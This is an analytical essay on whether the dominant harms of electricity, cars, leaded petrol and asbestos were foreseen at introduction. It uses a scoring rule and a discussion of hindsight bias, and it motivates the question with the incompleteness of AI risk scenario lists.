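# Were the Major Harms of Past General-Purpose Technologies Foreseen When They Were Introduced?

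## The question, and when a harm counts as foreseen

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that makes further inventions possible. Electricity is the textbook example, and the internet is a more recent one. These technologies have done a lot of damage as well as good, and people worried about them from early on. A technology's risk list is the set of harms that officials, insurers, engineers, companies and leading newspapers gave as reasons for caution. The question is how often that list included the dominant harm, meaning the largest harm the technology went on to do by the best present estimates. The measure is deaths where they can be counted, and otherwise people affected or money lost.

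### What a risk estimate leaves out

The question matters in practice because risk analysts work from a list of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a "set of triplets", {⟨sᵢ, lᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, where sᵢ is a scenario (something that can go wrong), lᵢ is its likelihood and xᵢ is its consequences. Anyone who wants a single number can multiply lᵢ by xᵢ for each scenario and add up the results. A scenario that nobody listed adds nothing to this total, however likely or deadly it is.

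An assessment's scenario set is the group of scenarios it works through, and its completeness is the share of the total risk that those scenarios cover. Suppose an assessment works through twenty scenarios, which together come to 100 expected deaths a year, but misses a twenty-first that would add another 300. The analysts have found 95% of the scenarios, but the assessment's completeness is 25%. Analysts can overlook a dozen small harms and still get the total about right, but the total is useless if they overlook the biggest one, so the dominant harm deserves most of the attention.

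The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, calls this gap "completeness" uncertainty, and distinguishes it from uncertainty about the numbers in a risk model and uncertainty about the model itself. A draft of the NRC's guidance gives "unknown phenomena that have not been recognized" as an example. The NRC includes this category even though the nuclear industry has decades of operating experience and a fairly fixed set of machines.

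*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, December 2025) says that published AI risk scenarios "are not yet comprehensive". Most cover a single domain, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons, and they usually don't trace the whole chain from the source of the danger to the damage. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which opens with the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl's line that a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam", goes further and argues that analysts have not even imagined many AI harms. It sorts catastrophes into those not yet imagined, those imagined but yet to happen, and those already observed. It also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. Unimagined disasters are a problem for even the simplest insurance model,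 which adds up the losses from each disaster in a period. An insurer using it needs some idea of how large a typical loss would be, and nobody can estimate that for a disaster they cannot describe.

History can supply a base rate for how often competent people who listed the expected harms of earlier new technologies left out the one that turned out to matter most. This is useful because nobody can tell which harms are missing from a current list by inspecting it.

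### Which technologies belong in the comparison

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper. Jovanovic and Rousseau restate its three criteria: the technology should spread to most sectors, get better and cheaper over time, and make it easier to invent new products and processes. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, prefer a list of six characteristics, including a new requirement that the technology have no close substitutes. That requirement excludes the felt-tip pen, which a sceptical historian had offered as an invention with many purposes and little importance. They also concede that the classification is a matter of degree, and that some technologies will fall just below any line one draws.

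Two of the standard cases in this debate fit the definition badly. Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, had a limited number of uses, and other substances could eventually replace them. Social media is better described as an application of a general-purpose technology, and Bekar and colleagues treat it as something that modern information technology made possible. Neither is among the examples in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), which include steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet, but those examples also omit the automobile.

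The comparison includes chlorofluorocarbons and social media because they often come up in arguments about foresight. A technology tends to become a standard example because its harm surprised people, so the miss rate in a sample of standard examples is probably higher than it would be in a random sample of technologies.

### The scoring rule

The rule scores each dominant harm at two dates. The earlier cut-off comes at the end of introduction, which covers the first ten years after somebody first sold the technology or opened it to users. The later one comes at mass use, the point at which about half the households or adults of the leading country used it. At each date the harm gets one of three scores:

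- Listed: the harm was on the risk list by then.
- Stated but unlisted: somebody had described the effect in print by then, but it was absent from the risk list, or people thought it harmless.
- Unstated: nobody has yet turned up a description from before that date.

The earlier date is the better test of foresight, since most of the damage still lies ahead and changing course is easier. By mass use, a harm may be listed either because someone predicted it or because it has already started killing people, and telling which requires checking the history.

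A false alarm is a predicted harm that did not occur, for reasons other than prevention. Without that condition, warnings that led people to prevent a harm would count as false alarms. An acute harm, such as an electrocution, affects identifiable people soon after a visible event. A diffuse harm is spread over many people or many years and can be detected only through statistics or measurements.

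Most disputes about whether "they knew" are disputes about what counts as a warning. The hardest part is deciding how specific a warning must be. "This will end badly" is too vague to help anyone, but no early warning would pass if it had to name the exact disease and the number of dead. A workable test is to imagine a reader who believed the warning completely and did everything it called for. If those measures would have addressed most of the dominant harm, the warning was specific enough. If they would have addressed only a small part of it, or none, the warning was about some other harm.

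It also matters whether the author thought the effect was bad. Someone can work out a consequence correctly but treat it as a curiosity, or even welcome it. That deserves scientific credit, but a risk analyst reading the work at the time would have found no reason for caution in it. Such cases score as "stated but unlisted".

A warning goes on the risk list only if it came from someone whose job was to look for trouble, or from someone with enough readers that others would hear about it. A prediction in an obscure pamphlet doesn't count, but one official naming the harm in an official publication is enough. Doubtful cases also get the more favourable score. These rules are deliberately generous, so that if a harm still counts as missed, an overly strict standard is unlikely to be the reason.

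The score does not depend on whether people foresaw how large a harm would be. Early warnings seldom included numbers, so a test of magnitude would mostly penalize people for not inventing them. The drawback is that a harm can score as listed even if everyone at the time thought it would be a thousandth of its eventual size. That error would distort the sum of consequences weighted by likelihood nearly as much as leaving the harm out. Where contemporaries did give an estimate, it is worth comparing with the outcome.

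### Why the archive always contains a prophet

Anyone who scores old warnings already knows what happened later, and this knowledge is surprisingly hard to put aside. The standard demonstration is *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Fischhoff gave students a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. The students had to judge how probable each outcome had been, based on the passage. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told something false.

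Students who were told no outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. False reports had a similar effect. Students told that the Gurkhas had won, which never happened, gave a Gurkha victory a probability of 38.4%, against 21.3% among those told no outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told an outcome also changed which facts students considered relevant. One sentence in the passage noted that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a group of Hebrew-speaking students, those told that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, against 4.28 among those told no outcome.

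Telling people to correct for this barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed what other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points. A historian has much the same task when deciding what an engineer in 1890 could have foreseen.

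Fischhoff tested students with short passages, so the average shift of ten points doesn't show how far a researcher with a stack of original documents would go wrong. Fischhoff also allows that learning an outcome can sometimes teach a person something real about the situation. The review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) reports more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject and describes the bias in people of different ages around the world. Attempts to replicate the original paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, records one success, in 2021, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. The successful study, by Chen and colleagues, had 890 participants and found a shift of 0.6 standard deviations. This large replication and the volume of other work make the direction of the bias fairly certain, but its size is less certain.

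Even an unbiased researcher would face a separate problem. When many people have written about a technology, a search of the archive for a known harm will usually succeed. Suppose 5,000 people wrote about a new technology, and each had a one in a thousand chance of mentioning any particular consequence, through insight or luck. The chance that at least one of them mentioned the consequence that later mattered is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. (The numbers are made up, and real authors copy each other, but the conclusion still holds.) The archive also describes hundreds of harms that never happened, but nobody looks for those.

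Hindsight then makes the lucky find look better than it was. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American surprise at Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the event, that signal was one of many, and they pointed in different directions.

The best defence against hindsight bias is to start from the documents of the time, list the dangers they name, and only then check whether the dominant harm is among them. The middle score, "stated but unlisted", covers a harm that someone predicted but that was not widely recognised. The lowest score, "unstated", is always provisional, because a newly found document could raise it. The review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who skip this work are left with "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

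### Asbestos, from dusty lungs to mesothelioma

Asbestos is not a general-purpose technology and is not counted here, but it is a good test of the rule because its history includes a famous early warning. Large-scale mining of white asbestos began at Thetford in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women factory inspectors in Britain, wrote about the dust in the inspectors' annual report. A medical inspector had examined the particles under a microscope and found them sharp and jagged, like glass. Deane wrote that where the dust hung in the air of a workroom, "the effects have been found to be injurious, as might have been expected".

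Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, their chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, present this as the earliest warning in a century of neglected ones. The historian Peter Bartrip disagrees. In *Too little, too late?* (1998), he argues that hindsight has dominated the study of early asbestos disease, and that historians have put together a few passing remarks and made them look like a warning. Asbestos was one of four dusty occupations in the 1898 report, but it got fewer than six lines in the next year's report, which ran to 536 pages. Thomas Oliver's *Dangerous Trades*, a standard work of 1902, mentioned it once in 891 pages, and a later book of Oliver's spent more than a hundred pages on dusty occupations without mentioning it at all. When the factory inspectors looked again in 1917, they found no further evidence against asbestos.

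Even the quotation has changed slightly. In the original wording, as Bartrip gives it, the evil effects of the dust had "attracted my attention". In Gee and Greenberg's version, they had "instigated a microscopic examination", which sounds more like action by an institution.

Bartrip argues convincingly that early warnings about asbestos were not prominent, but his case that there were few of them before the 1920s is harder to accept. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who said that nine fellow workers from the same room had died at around thirty. That year a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers, which by any reasonable standard puts the danger on the risk list.

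But the danger everybody had described up to this point was lung damage from breathing thick dust at work for years. The Factory Department's 1930 *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* firmly established that disease. Its medical author, Edward Merewether, studied 363 workers, and according to Gee and Greenberg a quarter of them had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate was 66% among those with twenty years or more in the job and zero among those with less than four. Reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers followed in the 1930s. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published a study showing ten times the normal risk of lung cancer after twenty years of exposure.

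Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, was the last of the asbestos diseases to be recognized. It is normally very rare and usually fatal within a year. Doctors noticed cases alongside asbestos exposure in the 1940s and 1950s, but the persuasive evidence came from the mining districts of South Africa in 1960. Of 47 patients, 45 had been exposed to asbestos. Many had never worked with it, and some had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease, which took about 40 years to appear. Mesothelioma also appears to account for most asbestos deaths. Gee and Greenberg cite a 1999 projection that it would cause about 250,000 of the 250,000 to 400,000 deaths from asbestos diseases in the European Union over the following 35 years.

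The score therefore depends heavily on what a warning had to contain:

| What the warning had to say | By 1889 | By 1900 | By 1950 | By 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos dust injures the lungs of people who work in it | unstated | listed | listed | listed |
| It scars the lungs, fatally, over many years | unstated | unstated | listed | listed |
| It causes lung cancer | unstated | unstated | listed | listed |
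| It causes mesothelioma | unstated | unstated | stated but unlisted | listed |

The 1889 column marks the end of the introduction period, if that period is counted from the Canadian mine. Deane wrote nine years after that cutoff. Mass use has no firm date, because nobody counted the households with asbestos in their walls. Imports into the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s, so 1975 is about the latest reasonable date. Moving the date back to 1950 changes the score for mesothelioma.

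Someone could call asbestos a foreseen disaster by picking the top row and stretching introduction to 1900, or an unforeseeable one by picking the bottom row. To help settle the matter, suppose the imaginary reader who believes everything was a factory owner reading Deane in 1898. He would have enclosed the machines and installed fans, which would have protected many workers' lungs but done little for the people who later sawed, sprayed and stripped asbestos insulation, or for the children on the dumps. When the American doctor Irving Selikoff examined insulation workers in the 1960s, he found they were at even greater risk than factory workers. By the rule, then, Deane foresaw a real harm of asbestos, but the dominant harm was larger and was unstated at introduction.

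### Failing to foresee, and failing to act

Failing to discover a harm is different from failing to prevent a known one, but histories like this one easily merge the two into a single story about neglect. Thomas Legge, the inspector who had examined asbestos dust in 1898, combined them in a 1934 book, regretting that "opportunities for discovery and prevention were badly missed". More foresight would not have fixed the later failure to prevent harm. After 1930 nobody in the British government could plead ignorance of asbestosis, but the regulations introduced in 1931 covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them in the 37 years to 1968.

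The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a second volume of case histories, is mostly about failures of this kind, which it calls "false negatives", instances where "early warnings existed but no preventive actions were taken". Much of industrial history fits that description. But these cases don't show that people generally foresee the worst harms, because they were included only if there was a warning to ignore. Failing to foresee a harm also calls for a different remedy from failing to act on a warning. Only better searching or earlier measurement can add a harm that nobody described to the set of scenarios. If analysts did describe the harm and nothing was done, they did their part, and the failure lies with whoever had the power to act.

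The same disease can count as foreseen or unforeseen, depending on when the person was exposed. Gee and Greenberg begin with a British surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47. The surgeon had spent four years between 1966 and 1973 as a student and trainee in a London hospital where damaged pipe insulation shed blue asbestos into the tunnels. The South African findings had been published in 1960, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused the disease, so this death belongs with the failures to act. If a pipe fitter had breathed the same dust in 1935 and later died of mesothelioma, that death would count as unforeseen, because no list of risks included the disease at the time of exposure.

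## Electric light and power, from the 1880s to the 1930s

Thomas Edison's company opened its Pearl Street power station in New York's financial district in 1882. The station supplied lamps in nearby buildings with direct current, which flows in one direction, at about 110 volts. Other companies were already lighting streets with arc lamps, which were far brighter and ran on thousands of volts. Counting from Pearl Street, the introduction period ended in 1892. Mass use came around 1925, when about half of American homes had electricity. Counting from the arc lamps instead would move the first cut-off a couple of years earlier but wouldn't change any scores.

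### Fire, glare and gas jobs

Insurers recognized the fire risk of electric lighting before Pearl Street opened. According to *NEC History*, one insurer had reported 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills by 1881. On 19 October that year, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' body, adopted a set of rules for electric lighting. Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) reprints them in full. Wires had to have 50% more capacity than the lamps needed, and two coats of insulation. Arc lamps needed glass globes to catch falling sparks, and any building supplied from outside needed a shut-off where the current entered. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply to the board and enclose a three-foot sample of the wire.

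Other early fears concerned much smaller harms. In an 1878 essay defending gas lamps, Robert Louis Stevenson called the new electric street light "obnoxious to the human eye", and complaints about glare and eye strain were common. Gas companies and lamplighters feared for their income, and the lamplighters did eventually lose their jobs.

### The wire panic of 1889

By the late 1880s Manhattan's streets were full of overhead wires for telegraphs, telephones, burglar alarms and arc lamps. Defunct companies had abandoned about a third of them, and the insulation on the rest was rotting. Chicago and most European cities made companies bury high-voltage lines, but New York did not. In April 1888 a broken telegraph wire that had picked up current from an arc-lighting line killed a fifteen-year-old boy. More deaths followed that spring, and the newspapers took up the subject.

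Edison's company was meanwhile losing business to George Westinghouse, who sold alternating current. This current reverses direction many times a second, which allows a transformer to raise its voltage so that it can be sent long distances cheaply, then lower it for use indoors. In June 1888 an engineer named Harold Brown began a public campaign to limit alternating current to 300 volts, which would have made it nearly useless for transmission. Edison lent him equipment, a laboratory and an assistant. At Columbia College in July, Brown gave a caged dog shocks of up to 1,000 volts of direct current. The dog survived, and Brown then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. He later killed calves and a horse in front of reporters, and helped arrange for New York's first electric chair to run on a Westinghouse generator. In August 1889 a newspaper published letters stolen from Brown's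 office showing that Edison's company had paid $5,000 towards buying Westinghouse generators.

On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, was working on supposedly low-voltage wires above a busy street near the city government's offices. One of them was touching a high-voltage line many blocks away, and the current killed him almost instantly. His body hung in the wires, burning and sparking, for most of an hour while thousands of people watched. A newspaper as far away as New Zealand reported the death under the headline *Terrible Fate. Lineman Burned to Death by an Electric Current*. Within days Mayor Hugh Grant ordered all high-voltage alternating-current arc lights shut off, according to History News Network. The companies went to court and lost in December. The city then cut the lines down, and many streets stayed dark for the rest of the winter.

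Officials were now speaking openly about the danger. The New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It* reported that the president of the city's Board of Health wanted an ordinance to limit the strength of the current, backed by systematic inspection. The editor of the *North American Review* asked Edison to write an article quickly, worrying in telegrams preserved in *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to North American Review* that the public would soon "have forgotten too much about the circumstances".

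The article was Edison's *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, which appeared that November. It gave the recorded toll as "nearly one hundred deaths". Edison argued that burying the wires would only move the deaths to "man-holes, houses, stores, and offices", because no known insulation could hold high voltages for long. The article recommended legal limits on voltage, but Edison personally preferred to ban alternating current altogether. His own New York network never exceeded 220 volts.

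Edison had a commercial interest in the dispute, and some of the published death counts were unreliable. The Worcester Spy reported that electric light wires were killing two or three men a week, or 100 to 150 a year, which is more than Edison's total for all recorded deaths. Westinghouse replied that New York had seen five accidental electrocutions in a year, compared with 87 deaths from streetcars and gas lighting. When Brown blamed Westinghouse's systems for 30 deaths, a trade magazine investigated and could attribute at most two to them. But people were dying, and not only linemen. Brown's *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison*, from that October, lists a clerk killed on a sidewalk and a fruit dealer among the September dead.

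Under the scoring rule, a warning counts whatever its motive, so electric shock counts as foreseen well before 1892. Edison was right about the danger, but his remedy was wrong, because engineers made alternating current safe enough to bring into homes and it became the standard almost everywhere.

### Fuses, earthing and the 1897 code

Insurers, who paid for the fires, did much of the safety work. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, which ran without a major electrical fire. Two regional insurers' organisations then backed his testing laboratory, which had two employees and $350 worth of equipment. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* dates the laboratory's first test to 24 March 1894. The laboratory grew into Underwriters Laboratories, whose "UL" mark still appears on electrical goods.

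By 1895 the United States had five conflicting wiring codes. Electrical, insurance and engineering bodies met in New York in March 1896 to agree on a single code, and sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*. This led to the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897, which required the generators of ordinary constant-voltage systems to have fuses, strips of metal that melt and break the circuit when too much current flows. The code set a maximum current for each thickness of wire to prevent overheating. It also required earthing in several places, such as the metal sheaths of outdoor cables. Earthing connects metal to the ground, which gives stray current a path other than through a person.

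Several of the rules addressed the kind of accident that killed Feeks. Companies could no longer put telegraph or telephone wires on the same cross-arm as power lines, and had to guard wires against accidental contact with other conductors. The code also told electricians that wires, "however well insulated, should always be treated as bare". Edison had spent much of his article on how insulation decays. The code provided for insulation failures but still allowed high voltage.

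### How many people shocks and fires kill

The best early figures on deaths from electricity come from the life insurer Metropolitan Life. In *Mortality from External Causes among Industrial Policyholders*, Dublin and Kopf counted 877 such deaths, excluding lightning, among the wage earners the company insured from 1911 to 1920. That is 0.9 deaths a year per 100,000 people and about 1% of all accidental deaths in their records, while falls killed thirteen times as many people as electricity did.

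*Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) reports 2,749 electrocutions in the United States from 2011 to 2020, including 281 in 2020. That is about 0.09 a year per 100,000 people, a tenth of the earlier rate. The comparison is rough because the earlier rate covers insured wage earners, who probably did more dangerous work than the average American. Still, the rate fell while people filled their homes and workplaces with electrical equipment. About 150 of the deaths each year now happen at work, according to ESFI's *Electrical Fatalities in the Workplace* (2025). Among electrocutions involving consumer products from 2018 to 2020, the most common cause was a hobby in which people burn patterns into wood with high voltage, often using parts from a microwave oven.

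Fire deaths are harder to track because the early figures count fires rather than deaths. Today electrical faults and equipment cause home fires that kill roughly 400 Americans a year, according to *Fatal electrical accident statistics*, a secondary source that credits the National Fire Protection Association. Shocks and electrical home fires together therefore kill about 700 Americans a year.

### Deaths from coal-fired power stations

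Pollution from power stations has killed far more people than that. Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, modelled how sulphur dioxide from 480 American coal plants drifted downwind and turned into fine particles. They compared each area's exposure to these particles with the death records of people aged 65 and over on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and attributed 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020 to the particles. Even without counting anyone under 65, the deaths averaged more than 43,000 a year up to 2007, about sixty times the present number from shocks and home fires. By 2020 they had fallen to 1,600 a year, as plants closed or installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust. At the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania, scrubbers cut the estimated deaths from 640 a year to 80.

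The total depends heavily on how toxic coal particles are. Henneman and colleagues found them about twice as deadly as fine particles in general, but some other studies have found little difference. With the standard risk figures for all fine particles, the total drops to between 200,000 and 240,000, which is still around 10,000 a year and doesn't change the ranking of the harms. *The impact of PM2.5 on mortality in older adults* supports the link with a different method. It compares places before and after coal plants closed and finds that closures reduced mortality by 3.6%.

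Gohlke, Hrynkow and Portier (2008), in *Health, Economy, and Environment*, estimated that coal-fired power caused about 196,000 deaths a year worldwide. The estimate is old, but it is large enough to make pollution the dominant harm of electricity, leaving aside warming from carbon dioxide. It does not subtract the deaths that electricity prevents. Tillett (2011), in *Public Health Impact of Coal and Electricity Consumption*, notes that electricity reduces the need to burn coal and wood indoors, which is very deadly. Gohlke and colleagues attributed about 1.5 million deaths a year to traditional fuels such as wood and dung. Electricity may well have prevented more deaths from smoke than it caused, though pollution from power stations still harms the people who live downwind.

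When the Pearl Street power station began burning coal in the middle of Manhattan, people already knew that coal smoke could kill. In 1880 Rollo Russell's pamphlet *London Fogs* had linked that winter's smoky fog to a surge in deaths in London. But campaigners against smoke mostly saw electricity as part of the cure. In 1902 a train driver in the smoky tunnel under New York's Park Avenue missed a signal and hit another train. The state then banned steam locomotives from most of Manhattan from 1908, and the railways switched to electric ones. Campaigners in Chicago wanted the Illinois Central railway to do the same. The campaigners were right that electric trains would clean the air beside the tracks, though power stations now burned much of the coal instead.

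City smoke inspectors complained about power stations, but mainly about black smoke. An owner in 1920 who did everything they asked would have burned the coal more completely and perhaps built a taller chimney. This would have got rid of the soot, but the station would still have released sulphur dioxide, an invisible gas that produces most of the deadly particles.

Sulphur from power stations became a public issue soon afterwards. By 1930 the House of Lords had held the city of Manchester liable for fumes from its Barton power station that damaged a farmer's land. Critics of the planned Battersea station in London warned that its fumes would damage buildings and parks, and it opened in 1933 with equipment to wash sulphur out of the exhaust. That was more than 75 years before Keystone got its scrubbers. The American deaths since 1999 therefore resulted mostly from a failure to act on a known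 harm, even though it was missing from the early risk list.

### When the supply fails

Societies also came to depend on a continuous supply of electricity. On 14 August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, a control room's alarm software failed, and the fault spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. A months-long national blackout could be far worse, but only past harm counts towards the dominant harm.

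New Yorkers experienced this on a small scale in the dark winter after Feeks's death, when most of them still had gas or oil lamps. The clearest early warning is E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops*, published in 1909, in which people live alone in underground cells and depend on a vast machine for air, food, light and conversation. They have forgotten how to repair it, and the equipment that does the repairs breaks down too. When the machine stops, they die. The story is specific enough to count as a description of the harm, because a reader who took it seriously would have kept some way of living without the machine. But a short story in a small literary review would not by itself put the harm on the risk list.

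Officials came to recognise the danger of dependence on electricity because of strikes. Britain's Emergency Powers Act of 1920 allowed the government to declare an emergency if someone threatened the supply of food, water, fuel or light. Parliament had deliberate interference in mind, not a technical fault that spreads across a network. Because the case is doubtful, dependence gets the more favourable score, "listed by 1925".

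Coal pollution is the other harm that is difficult to score. It scores as "stated but unlisted" at both dates, because people had described deaths from coal smoke but the risk list for electricity did not include them. An official document from before 1925 that named sulphur from power stations as a danger to health would raise the later score. Such a document could well exist, since the Battersea dispute began only a few years after 1925.

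| Harm | By 1892 | By 1925 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | listed | listed |
| Electrical fire | listed | listed |
| Deaths from coal-fired power stations (dominant harm) | stated but unlisted | stated but unlisted |
| Dependence on the grid | unstated | listed |

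## The automobile and leaded petrol, from the 1890s to the 1970s

Carl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler built petrol-driven vehicles in Germany in the 1880s, but the car first became fashionable in France. The Paris firm Panhard & Levassor licensed Daimler's engine and began selling cars in 1891, so the introduction period ended in 1901. Benz had sold a few cars from 1888, and counting from then would move the cut-off to 1898 and change only the score for urban sprawl. Mass use came around 1925, when about half of American families owned a car.

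### Dust, chickens and frightened horses

Cars quickly met opposition. Ladd's *Autophobia* describes villagers complaining that engines were noisy, that tyres threw dust over their homes and gardens, that horses bolted, and that drivers ran over thousands of dogs and chickens. In 1909, farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across the roads and trapped thirteen cars. The horse-and-cart trade was probably responsible for a 1908 English poster that accused "reckless motorists" of killing children and of poisoning "the air we breathe".

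The trouble with horses ended when they left the roads, and better road surfaces dealt with the dust. Some other fears were false alarms. Woodrow Wilson, then president of Princeton University, said in 1906 that nothing had done more to spread "socialistic feeling" in America than the car, because it made the rich look arrogant. But within a few years Ford was selling the Model T to farmers.

People saw from the start that motor vehicles could be dangerous. Britain's Red Flag law of 1865 limited steam engines on the roads to two miles an hour in town and required a man to walk ahead with a flag to warn passers-by. Parliament passed it for fear that the engines might explode, and repealed it in 1896. That August a car giving demonstration rides in London killed a pedestrian, Bridget Driscoll, and the coroner said he hoped such a thing would never happen again. The Swiss canton of Graubünden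 banned all cars in 1900. Elsewhere the usual limit in towns was about ten miles an hour, the speed of a trotting horse.

A reader who took these warnings seriously would have kept that limit, and cars moving at ten miles an hour kill very few people. Crash deaths therefore score as "listed" by 1901.

### 210,000 deaths in ten years

The eventual number of deaths was harder to foresee. Cars killed only a few dozen Americans in 1900, and the vehicles they replaced were dangerous too. The transport researcher Eric Morris estimates that horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in New York that year. City residents also had good reason to want cars, since New York had more than 100,000 horses, each producing perhaps twenty pounds of manure a day. Enthusiasts predicted that cars would make the streets cleaner, which was correct as far as manure was concerned.

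The historian Peter Norton estimates in *Fighting Traffic* that traffic accidents killed more than 210,000 Americans from 1920 to 1929, four times as many as in the previous decade. Most were pedestrians, and about half were children. To predict this in 1900, someone would have had to foresee that ordinary families would own cars, at a time when many owners were rich enough to employ a chauffeur. It is unclear whether anyone did, though the coroner in the Driscoll case evidently did not.

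By the 1920s the danger of cars was already apparent. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* shows that judges, juries, police and most newspapers blamed drivers. Newspaper cartoonists drew the grim reaper at the wheel. In 1913 New York's highest court had called it "common knowledge" that the size and weight of cars could make them a serious danger. In 1923 a judge in New York City's traffic court said that nobody had "any inherent right to run an automobile at all", and that the state could withdraw the privilege entirely.

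Road deaths after 1930 reflected a failure to act on a danger that was already widely known. In 1923 campaigners in Cincinnati proposed a law requiring every car in the city to have a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour. Car makers gathered enough support to defeat it, according to Scientific American's *Why America's Love Affair with Cars Is No Accident*. Around this time Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his friends that bad publicity could bring "almost unbearable restrictions". The industry tried to persuade people that streets were for vehicles. It popularised the insult "jaywalker", and the American Automobile Association became the main supplier of safety lessons to schools. By 1930 pedestrians had lost their claim to most of the street.

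### How many people cars have killed

Miner, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Car harm*, estimated that cars and the system built around them have killed 60 to 80 million people, about as many as the two world wars. They put the current toll at 1.67 million a year, or one death in 34. It breaks down as follows:

| Cause | Deaths in 2019 | Deaths since the car's invention |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1.30 million | 54 to 69 million |
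| Air pollution from traffic | 0.25 million | 6.3 to 9 million |
| Lead from fuel, batteries and paint | 0.12 million | 0.9 to 5.7 million |

The crash figures include motorcycles, buses and lorries. The pollution and lead figures come from models and are less certain. Miner and colleagues lacked the data to count deaths from sitting in cars instead of walking, and they did not subtract lives that cars save. The table also omits carbon dioxide from exhausts.

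Crashes are still the largest harm, though deaths from them have fallen. They killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). The 21% is the fall in deaths per head of population since 2011. iRAP's *WHO new data* reports that the number of deaths fell by 9%, while the world added more than a billion motor vehicles. American deaths rose to a recent high of more than 43,000 in 2021 and fell to about 36,600 in 2025, according to AP's *Road deaths declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries* (2026).

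People therefore recognised the car's main harm, road deaths, as a risk from the beginning, unlike the main harm of electricity. Road deaths were also hard to overlook, because there was a visible victim and a driver to blame, while the harm from lead was much harder to see.

### The search for a quieter engine

Leaded petrol began as an attempt to waste less fuel. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, said that cars of the time used about 5% of the energy in their petrol. An engine gets more energy from its fuel if it compresses the mixture of petrol and air more before lighting it. But at high compression the mixture can burn sixty or seventy times too fast, which makes a knocking sound and may damage the engine.

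Kettering's team tried one additive after another, including iodine, which worked. On 9 December 1921, the date given in The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*, they tested tetraethyl lead, and the engine ran more quietly and with more power. Thomas Midgley, the chemist in charge, later developed chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants. General Motors and its partners sold the new fuel as "Ethyl", a name that avoided the word "lead".

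Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, and the first warning about adding it to petrol came before leaded petrol went on sale. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* describes an October 1922 letter to the US Public Health Service from William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor. Clark called tetraethyl lead "a serious menace to the public health" and thought lead dust would probably hang in the air near the ground on busy streets. A senior official at the Service proposed an investigation. The director of the division that would have done the work objected that it might take a year, and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. He suggested asking the industry for data.

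The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked about lead from the fuel. Midgley replied that the companies had given the question "very serious consideration" but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. The fuel went on sale on 1 February 1923.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. The company asked the bureau to keep the study out of the press, and the bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" even in their own letters, in case these leaked. By the late summer of 1924 the newly formed Ethyl Corporation had a contract that required its approval for anything the bureau published on the subject.

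### "Looney gas"

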